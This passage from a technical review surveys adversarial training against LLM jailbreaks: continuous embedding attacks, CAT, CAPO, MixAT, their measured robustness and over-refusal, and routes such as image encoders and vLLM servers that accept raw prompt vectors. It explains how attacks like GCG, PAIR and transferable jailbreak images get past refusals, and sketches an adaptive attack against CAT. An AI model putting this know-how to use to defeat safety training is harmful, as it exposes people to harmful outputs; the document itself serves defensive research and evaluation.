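The outer update then lowers the following sum, where v is an ordinary request and u a good answer to it:

log p(h | E[x] + δ*) − log p(r | E[x] + δ*) − log p(u | v)

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely under attack, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful in ordinary conversations, since it could otherwise achieve a low loss by refusing everything. CAPO drops the ordinary conversations. Its loss is based on how far the model has shifted from the harmful answer towards the refusal, compared with the original model. Any deviation from a fixed target is penalised, including shifting too far.

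The radius ε was mostly 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding, although an appendix lists 30% for two models. If a token's embedding has average length, moving it by 5% keeps its cosine similarity with the original above 0.998, so the moved vector almost certainly rounds back to the same token. The model therefore trains on vectors that nearly all round to the plain harmful request. A GCG suffix adds new tokens after the request and doesn't change the request's embeddings, so it isn't obvious that this training should help against GCG.

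The inner attack takes 10 gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model counting forward and backward passes. Each step updates every embedding vector at once, with no candidates to test. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, runs five GCG steps per attack but tests 512 candidates at each step, which takes 2,570 passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. R2D2 therefore uses about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT, partly because CAPO and CAT have shorter runs and smaller batches.

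### Resistance to suffixes

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, none of which they had used in training. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training. It also gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, that the model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
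|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
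| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, while PAIR's barely changed on two of them. The test used 40 requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The gains in robustness seem to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO loss without an attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3. With a single attack step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points on Gemma. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under the continuous attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by the standard test those figures imply a sample of only four models.

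An embedding attack with no distance limit drove the target loss to zero on every trained model, low enough for a compliant opening to every harmful request. So CAT teaches a model to resist only vectors close to a request, and it widens the gap between the two kinds of attack. On Zephyr, GCG's success fell from 75% to 5% while the unconstrained embedding attack still worked. This counts against using an unconstrained embedding attack to measure the danger from suffixes.

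Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the vectors between a model's layers as well as those at its input. They reasoned that the internal vectors represent more abstract features, so perturbing them in training might remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. Below, the Llama 2 column for trained models gives results for training that perturbs input vectors only. The Llama 3 columns compare ordinary refusal training, which uses no attack, with training that perturbs both input and internal vectors.

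| Text attack | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, input vectors | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, no attack | Llama 3 8B, input and internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 4.3% | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 1.9% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

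On Llama 3, ordinary refusal training already removed most of GCG's success, whereas training without attacks on Gemma and Phi-3 did not. The two groups used different losses and data, so the benefit of adding perturbations probably depends on how much good refusal training a model has already had. Perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, which succeeded slightly more often after ordinary refusal training than before it.

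Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered almost all harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge model counted as successful attacks were not, so the true success rates may be lower. They also manually found a prompt that got past the trained Llama 3 by presenting the request as a question about a history lesson.

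### Rewording the request

*MixAT* (2025) tested CAT against a wider set of attacks and counted a request as broken if any of seven attempts worked, including the plain request. Three of the others reword the request: PAIR, the similar TAP, and PAP, which uses fixed persuasion strategies. The table gives success rates for the original model, the model trained with CAT, and the model trained with the paper's own method, also called MixAT.

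| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% → 12.5% → 12.5% | 47.5% → 7.5% → 22.5% | 70% → 5% → 5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% → 0% → 5% | 82.5% → 5% → 0% | 100% → 2.5% → 0% |
| PAP | 87.5% → 25% → 0% | 45% → 30% → 0% | 57.5% → 30% → 0% |
| TAP | 85% → 27.5% → 0% | 47.5% → 47.5% → 2.5% | 75% → 62.5% → 5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% → 55% → 0% | 67.5% → 70% → 2.5% | 82.5% → 72.5% → 7.5% |
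| Any of the seven | 100% → 67.5% → 15% | 90% → 82.5% → 25% | 100% → 92.5% → 15% |

CAT stopped nearly all the human-written jailbreaks and cut GCG's success by at least 80%, but on Llama 3 it did nothing against PAIR or TAP. Small perturbations to a request's vectors apparently reproduce the effect of adding a suffix, but not of rewording the request.

MixAT tests this explanation by changing where the perturbations start. For half of the training batches, it first rewrites the request with PAP and then perturbs the vectors of the rewritten text. This cut the pooled rate to between 15% and 25%. PAP's success rate of 0% is unsurprising, since the models had trained on such paraphrases, but the rates for PAIR and TAP also fell to 7.5% or less, even though neither attack was used in training.

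Neither paraphrases nor embedding perturbations were enough alone. Training only on paraphrases left a pooled rate of 77.5% on Zephyr, and GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. Training on both kinds of example separately, without perturbing the paraphrases, left 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. This is worse than MixAT by only three and five requests out of 40, respectively, so the advantage of combining the two in one example is uncertain. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them during training, roughly doubled the pooled rate on both models.

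On Llama 3, MixAT did worse against GCG than CAT did. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the pooled rate to 15%, but raised the cost of training Llama 3 from about $8 to $64.

These models also refuse many harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the original models answered at least 98% of them. After CAT, the three models in the table answered 48% to 52%, and after MixAT 40% to 74%. Some of the resistance to text attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. Zephyr still answered 95% of simple harmless requests after CAT, so testing only on those would miss much of the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues had found a milder version of it when they asked Zephyr 5,700 MMLU questions in its normal chat format. The original model refused none,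 the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

The measurements are noisy. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to the CAT version of Zephyr in the 2024 paper and on 42.5% in *MixAT*'s test of the released model. For R2D2, the 2024 paper reports a PAIR success rate of 60% in one place and 40% in another, and *MixAT* reports 7.5%. Each test used 40 requests, and PAIR's results can vary from run to run.

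The choice of attacks also affects how robust CAT appears. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of only 5% against the released CAT version of Zephyr across plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. This average leaves out the three attacks that got past CAT most often.

Their own contribution is to give more weight in training to the examples where the model does worst. Each weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a small τ concentrates the weight on the highest losses. With τ = 1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight. This roughly halved CAPO's average on Mistral 7B, from 44% to 21%. One version trained on Llama 3 reached 0%, but it answered only 65% of the simple harmless requests. Reweighting can only emphasise failures that the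 training attack finds, so it can't replace examples with different wording.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain more generally what continuous training misses. Models trained this way still answer some harmful requests when they are translated or put in the past tense. The paper separates two errors. One comes from failing to find the worst perturbation near each training request, and continuous attacks keep this error small. The other comes from training on too few kinds of request, and a better attack around the same requests doesn't reduce it.

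Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only continuing it. They give it a harmful answer and have it generate prompts that could have produced it. From 1,000 prompts per answer, they keep the 16 that work best on the model they are training. They then run continuous adversarial training on those prompts, limiting how far the vectors move only by the number of attack steps. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods. Like MixAT, their method is based on the idea that text and vector attacks cover different failures.

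### A simplified model of why training transfers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to prove that training a model against embedding attacks should protect it against text attacks. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Here the task is linear regression, and each prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for a hidden vector w, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The model is a one-layer transformer with linear attention. An embedding matrix W multiplies every xᵢ before the transformer processes it.

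During training, the attacker may shift each embedding Wxᵢ by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last M of the raw xᵢ by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the squared error under the test attack is at most:

O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound for every M and ρ.

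The protection comes from shrinking every prediction toward 0, as a one-dimensional case shows. Suppose W = 1, the xᵢ have variance 1 and the prompt contains many examples. By the paper's formula, the trained model predicts ŵx/(1 + ε²), where ŵ is its estimate of w from the examples. An attacker who changes the examples changes ŵ, but the model divides that change by 1 + ε². With ε = 1, an attack that would have moved the prediction by 4 moves it by 2, but a correct answer of 2 becomes 1 even without an attack. With ε = 3, the attack moves the prediction by 0.4 and the answer becomes 0.2. As ε grows, the prediction approaches 0 whatever the prompt contains, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The O(1) term in the bound allows for this error. A moderate ε can still be a good compromise, since it removes more error under a strong attack than it adds.

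Fu and Wang say the bound "clearly explains" why continuous training stops jailbreaks written in tokens. The bound supports a weaker conclusion, because their test attacker isn't restricted to tokens. Shifting a raw input by δ, with length at most ρ, shifts its embedding continuously by Wδ, with length at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of W. If the training radius ε is at least that large, the training attack already covers everything the test attacker can do. Real token swaps move between fixed points, usually by much more than ε, and the theory doesn't model them.

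The proof also simplifies by analysing training on a surrogate loss that is never lower than the real one and by assuming a particular starting point for the parameters. A falling upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls. The attacker in the model makes a numerical prediction less accurate, whereas a jailbreak has to draw out a particular kind of answer.

The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang modify CAT to penalize their variance and call the result ER-CAT. They compared the two methods on six models with six text attacks. The attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT in 18 of the 36 comparisons, more often in 13, and equally often in 5. ER-CAT did better than CAT against every attack on Llama 2 and worse against every attack on Vicuna.

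They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma 2B | 64% | 42% | 40% |

ER-CAT kept much more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, but less on the other four models. Even the gains may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower safety weight would by itself tend to preserve usefulness and weaken resistance to attacks, which is the pattern on Vicuna. Changing the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 made little difference, and Fu and Wang report no run with the lower weight and no penalty. The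 experiments therefore give little support to the theory, although CAT's large losses in usefulness are still informative.

### Useful training is not yet a secure defence

Image research gives some reason to take adversarial training seriously. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference that had only hidden the gradients. Adversarial training survived such tests, though it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of attack not used in training. CAT doesn't appear to hide gradients either, since the unconstrained embedding attack followed them to a loss of zero.

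But most of the text attacks above ran with standard settings, and an attacker who studies a defence can do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, including some by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares attacks optimised against each defence with attacks carried over from the undefended model. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 cases, but the carried-over attacks did better in the other eight, so an evaluator should run both.

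The Gemini results concern instructions hidden in data, not harmful requests, and neither paper establishes how CAT would fare. A search in October 2026 found no published adaptive attack aimed specifically at CAT. An obvious one would reword the request and then search for a suffix, since CAT stops suffixes much better than rewording. MixAT's models were trained on some rewordings, but they are more likely to comply at least once when an attacker keeps trying. On its Llama 3 model, raising the sampling temperature hardly changed the average success rate but increased the chance that at least one of ten answers would be harmful.

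## Systems in which an attacker can supply vectors

How much a model's weakness to free vectors matters depends on what outsiders can send it. A chat website accepts text, while someone who has downloaded a model can set every number that enters its first layer. Other systems fall between these extremes because they accept images or audio, or their server software accepts precomputed vectors.

### Text boxes and downloaded weights

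A service that accepts only strings or token IDs does the embedding lookup itself, so every input vector is a row of the embedding matrix E and embedding attacks are impossible. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone running the model can skip the lookup and supply their own vectors. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues listed several harms that attackers could cause this way without using a company's service, including instructions for writing malicious software, misinformation, and bots that reply to real people on social media.

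### Images and sound

An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a projector usually then converts them to the vector length the language model uses. An attacker who has the weights of the whole system can backpropagate through both components to the pixels, as the 2023 image attacks did with complete success.

The encoder still limits the attacker. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. If the encoder turns it into 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers, those vectors can hold about 16.8 million bits at 16 bits per number. Pictures can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible vectors. But 1.2 million bits is still about 4,000 times what a 20-token suffix can hold in Llama 2.

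An outsider attacking a hosted model has no gradient to follow, so they have to optimise the picture on a public model and hope that it transfers. Two groups reported in 2024 that such pictures did not transfer between vision-language models, which read both images and text, although text jailbreaks often do. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference with two networks that compute the same function from different internal vectors:

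first network: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second network: f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

One network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector for input x and w is a list of output weights. A second network has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and multiplies it by the invertible matrix Q before applying w, so Q cancels out and any change to x affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds δ to the internal vector, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). With w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1 and the second does not change. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an average effect on the second about 1.2% as large, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

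Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but experiments on 16 vision-language models gave a consistent result. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to find text suffixes on two models at a time, then tested them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher when the underlying language model was the same. The attack also transferred when they optimised the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels. They conclude that image attacks fail to transfer because the projectors differ from model to model.

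A later paper by Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, shows that pictures can transfer if the attacker optimises them differently. They used a single 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL, to build one picture to accompany many harmful requests. During the optimisation, they randomly moved, turned and resized the picture, penalised rough pixel patterns, and rewarded answers close in meaning to the target instead of one exact wording. The table gives success rates without an attack and with the picture.

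| Requests | Model used to build the picture | Five other open models, average |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 18% → 82% | 41% → 71% |
| AdvBench | 0.4% → 73% | 6% → 52% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26% → 57% | 35% → 58% |

The attack also rewords each request, which accounts for part of the gain. In a test on four of the five other models, the rewording alone succeeded on 41% of SafeBench requests, and adding the picture raised this to 72%. Attacks optimised without the random changes failed to transfer, as usual. An older method that overfitted in this way reached 98% on the model it was built on but averaged 20% on the others, half the rate with no attack.

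The successful pictures contained shapes that look like writing. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models recognise these shapes as cues, since developers commonly train them to read text in images. If so, a picture transfers when it resembles something that any model would recognise, which fits the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. The transferable part of the attack may therefore use little of the freedom that continuous pixels provide. FigStep, an attack that writes an incomplete list into a picture and asks the model to complete it, averaged 67% on the same five models without gradients, although it needs a new picture for each request.

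The picture was less effective against commercial models. Cui and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku with requests that left out the most harmful topics, and average success rose from 20% to 32%. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have received about 50 requests, so the rise on Claude 3 Haiku from 6% to 16% is about five requests. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. In the tests on open models, pictures transferred better when the model used to build them was larger and the target was smaller.

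Audio also passes through an encoder, and in 2023 Schwinn and colleagues counted it among the inputs that expose a model to continuous attacks. All the experiments above used images, so audio encoders might restrict an attacker more or less than image encoders do.

### Servers that accept vectors

Some server software lets a client skip the lookup and send vectors in place of text. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a popular open-source program that runs language models, describes this option. In the chat form, the server adds the usual markers around the client's vectors, but in the plain completion form, the client supplies vectors for the entire prompt, including the developer's instructions and the turn markers. The client then controls every position, which Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem requires and which attackers of chat models usually can't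 do.

NVIDIA lists caching, custom embedding models and the protection of confidential prompts as reasons for operators to offer this. Protecting prompts takes more than the ordinary embedding lookup, because anyone with the embedding matrix can match each vector to its row and read the text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a proxy that receives text, converts it to vectors and forwards them to the model. An outsider who can reach only the proxy is limited to the vectors it produces, but one who can reach the server behind it can send any vectors.

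AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions retrieval pipelines as another source of vectors. A retrieval system searches a collection for material relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt, usually as text. If it adds vectors instead, an attacker who can only plant a document in the collection can influence those vectors only through the encoder, as with a picture. An attacker who can write to the vector store can bypass the encoder. Researchers have also studied attackers who tamper with embeddings inside a deployment pipeline.

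The vLLM option is off by default, and the documentation says to enable it only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. vLLM's *Security* also describes a limit on the memory a client's vectors may take up, which is 2 GiB by default. That is enough for about 262,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, so the limit protects the server's memory but doesn't hinder an embedding attack. The same guide warns that the server's access key covers only some of its addresses, and that others reach the same model without a key. An operator who accepts vectors and relies on the key alone may therefore be accepting them from people who don't have it.

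NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how malicious prompt embeddings could crash a vLLM server and possibly let the sender run code on it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), the repair in version 0.11.1 only turned off the option to accept prompt embeddings by default, and the underlying flaw remained until version 0.13.0. This implies that the affected earlier versions accepted vectors unless operators had disabled the option. Version 0.26.0 fixed a later way to bypass the check on incoming vectors, according to *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

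A similar flaw affected embeddings of images and other media. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62372 Detail*, before version 0.11.1, users could crash servers for multimodal models by sending embeddings of the wrong shape, even if the model wasn't meant to support such inputs. All four records concern software faults, and they don't show that anyone has used these routes to get past a refusal.

A server could block embedding attacks by rejecting any vector that is not a row of E. But then clients might as well send token numbers, and the option to send vectors would no longer work for custom embedding models or encoders.

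An outsider who can send vectors but doesn't have the model's weights needs another way to choose the vectors. Gupta and colleagues tested one way, optimising 80 vectors on one language model and using them on others with the same vector length. The vectors almost never worked between independently developed models. But when the team fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions, vectors optimised on one version often worked as well on another. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, against less than 0.05 for independent models. So a company that privately fine-tunes a public model and accepts vectors may be open to attacks that outsiders prepare on the public version. The attack's strength varied widely between repeated runs, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models.

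### Two answers about realism

Beyer and colleagues call embedding attacks impractical in the real world because most threat models assume an attacker who can only send strings to a hidden model. Schwinn and colleagues call them "an important threat model in open-source LLMs". Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann are co-authors of both papers. The two statements are compatible because they describe different attackers. The servers above are a small exception to the first statement because they accept vectors for hosted models.

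Researchers still disagree about whether an evaluation should include an attacker that the system doesn't currently face. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues argued for constraining the attacker as little as possible, because a defence built for a narrow set of attacks is more likely to fail when one of the constraints is removed. Their example was a defence that checked every part of a prompt for harmful instructions and had a proven guarantee. They replaced the harmful words in the prompt with vague ones and put the harmful goal in the opening of the response that the attack tried to elicit. The defence missed the attack because its guarantee depended on the prompt containing a harmful instruction.

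The same thing can happen to a text-only model if its developer later adds an image encoder. The input vectors then no longer have to be rows of E, and refusals that worked against text attacks may not work against pictures. An embedding test would give early warning of this, but nearly all ordinary safety-trained models fail that test, so it doesn't show which of them would do badly with pictures.

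### If an attacker can fine-tune the model anyway

Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, or download a model such as Dolphin that already lacks them. According to this objection, the embedding attack therefore gives its user no new ability and reveals no risk from open models that wasn't already known.

Schwinn and colleagues reply that their attack takes less computation than fine-tuning and needs no examples of harmful answers. An attacker can optimise it on a single harmful instruction, so it is easier to use for someone with little hardware and no training data.

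These savings matter less than they seem. The fine-tuning run was short too, and its training conversations came from a dataset that Anthropic had already published. Fine-tuning is also needed only once, after which the model works in ordinary software and its owner can share it. At 5 seconds per request, optimising separate vectors for 10,000 requests would take about 14 hours. A universal set of vectors avoids this repeated optimisation and is a tiny file to share (one vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes), but everyone who uses it needs software that accepts vectors. Schwinn and colleagues also found in 2023 that attacked models sometimes got stuck repeating one phrase, though the researchers expected this to be easy to fix.

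For someone who already has the weights, the embedding attack is mostly a convenience, so the objection is right that it adds little risk. By the same argument, the owner of an open model doesn't need GCG or any other jailbreak either. The objection therefore gives no reason to trust an open model's refusals, and it implies that testing with only prompts or only vectors may understate what the owner can do.

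The objection that an attacker could fine-tune the model instead has less force in two cases. In the first, the attacker can send vectors to a server but can't train the model behind it. In the second, the model has been trained to resist fine-tuning, as TAR was. If that resistance held, supplying vectors could become the easiest remaining attack, and a developer would have to test for it separately, because resistance to changed parameters doesn't guarantee resistance to changed inputs.

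### What each developer should conclude

A developer who releases weights should assume that users can remove the refusals, whether by supplying vectors or by fine-tuning. An embedding success rate of 100% therefore adds little new information. It is more useful to measure what the model can do once it no longer refuses. Fine-tuning usually tests this better than an embedding attack, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data limits those capabilities more directly than further refusal training. If the developer claims that the safeguards survive tampering, success with either attack is evidence against the claim.

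Beyer and colleagues' argument is more convincing for a developer who offers only text access. A successful embedding attack on the developer's own copy is a reason to search harder for text that has the same effect, but customers can't carry out the embedding attack themselves. Text attacks, including those that make thousands of attempts per request, are a fairer test of the service. This holds only while every route into the model accepts text alone and the weights stay secret, since anyone who stole the weights could run the same attacks as the owner of an open model. A developer who fine-tuned a public model should also expect attackers to search for jailbreak text on the public version and try it on the service.

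An attacker who can submit images to a system has more freedom than one limited to text, but less than an embedding attack assumes. The developer's most informative test is to optimise images through the system's own encoder. This uses gradients that outsiders lack, but a customer could upload any image it finds. If these images succeed, the problem is more urgent than if only arbitrary vectors do, because a customer might find the same weakness with images optimised on a public model. The service should also refuse image embeddings computed by the client, since these bypass the encoder and allow an embedding attack.
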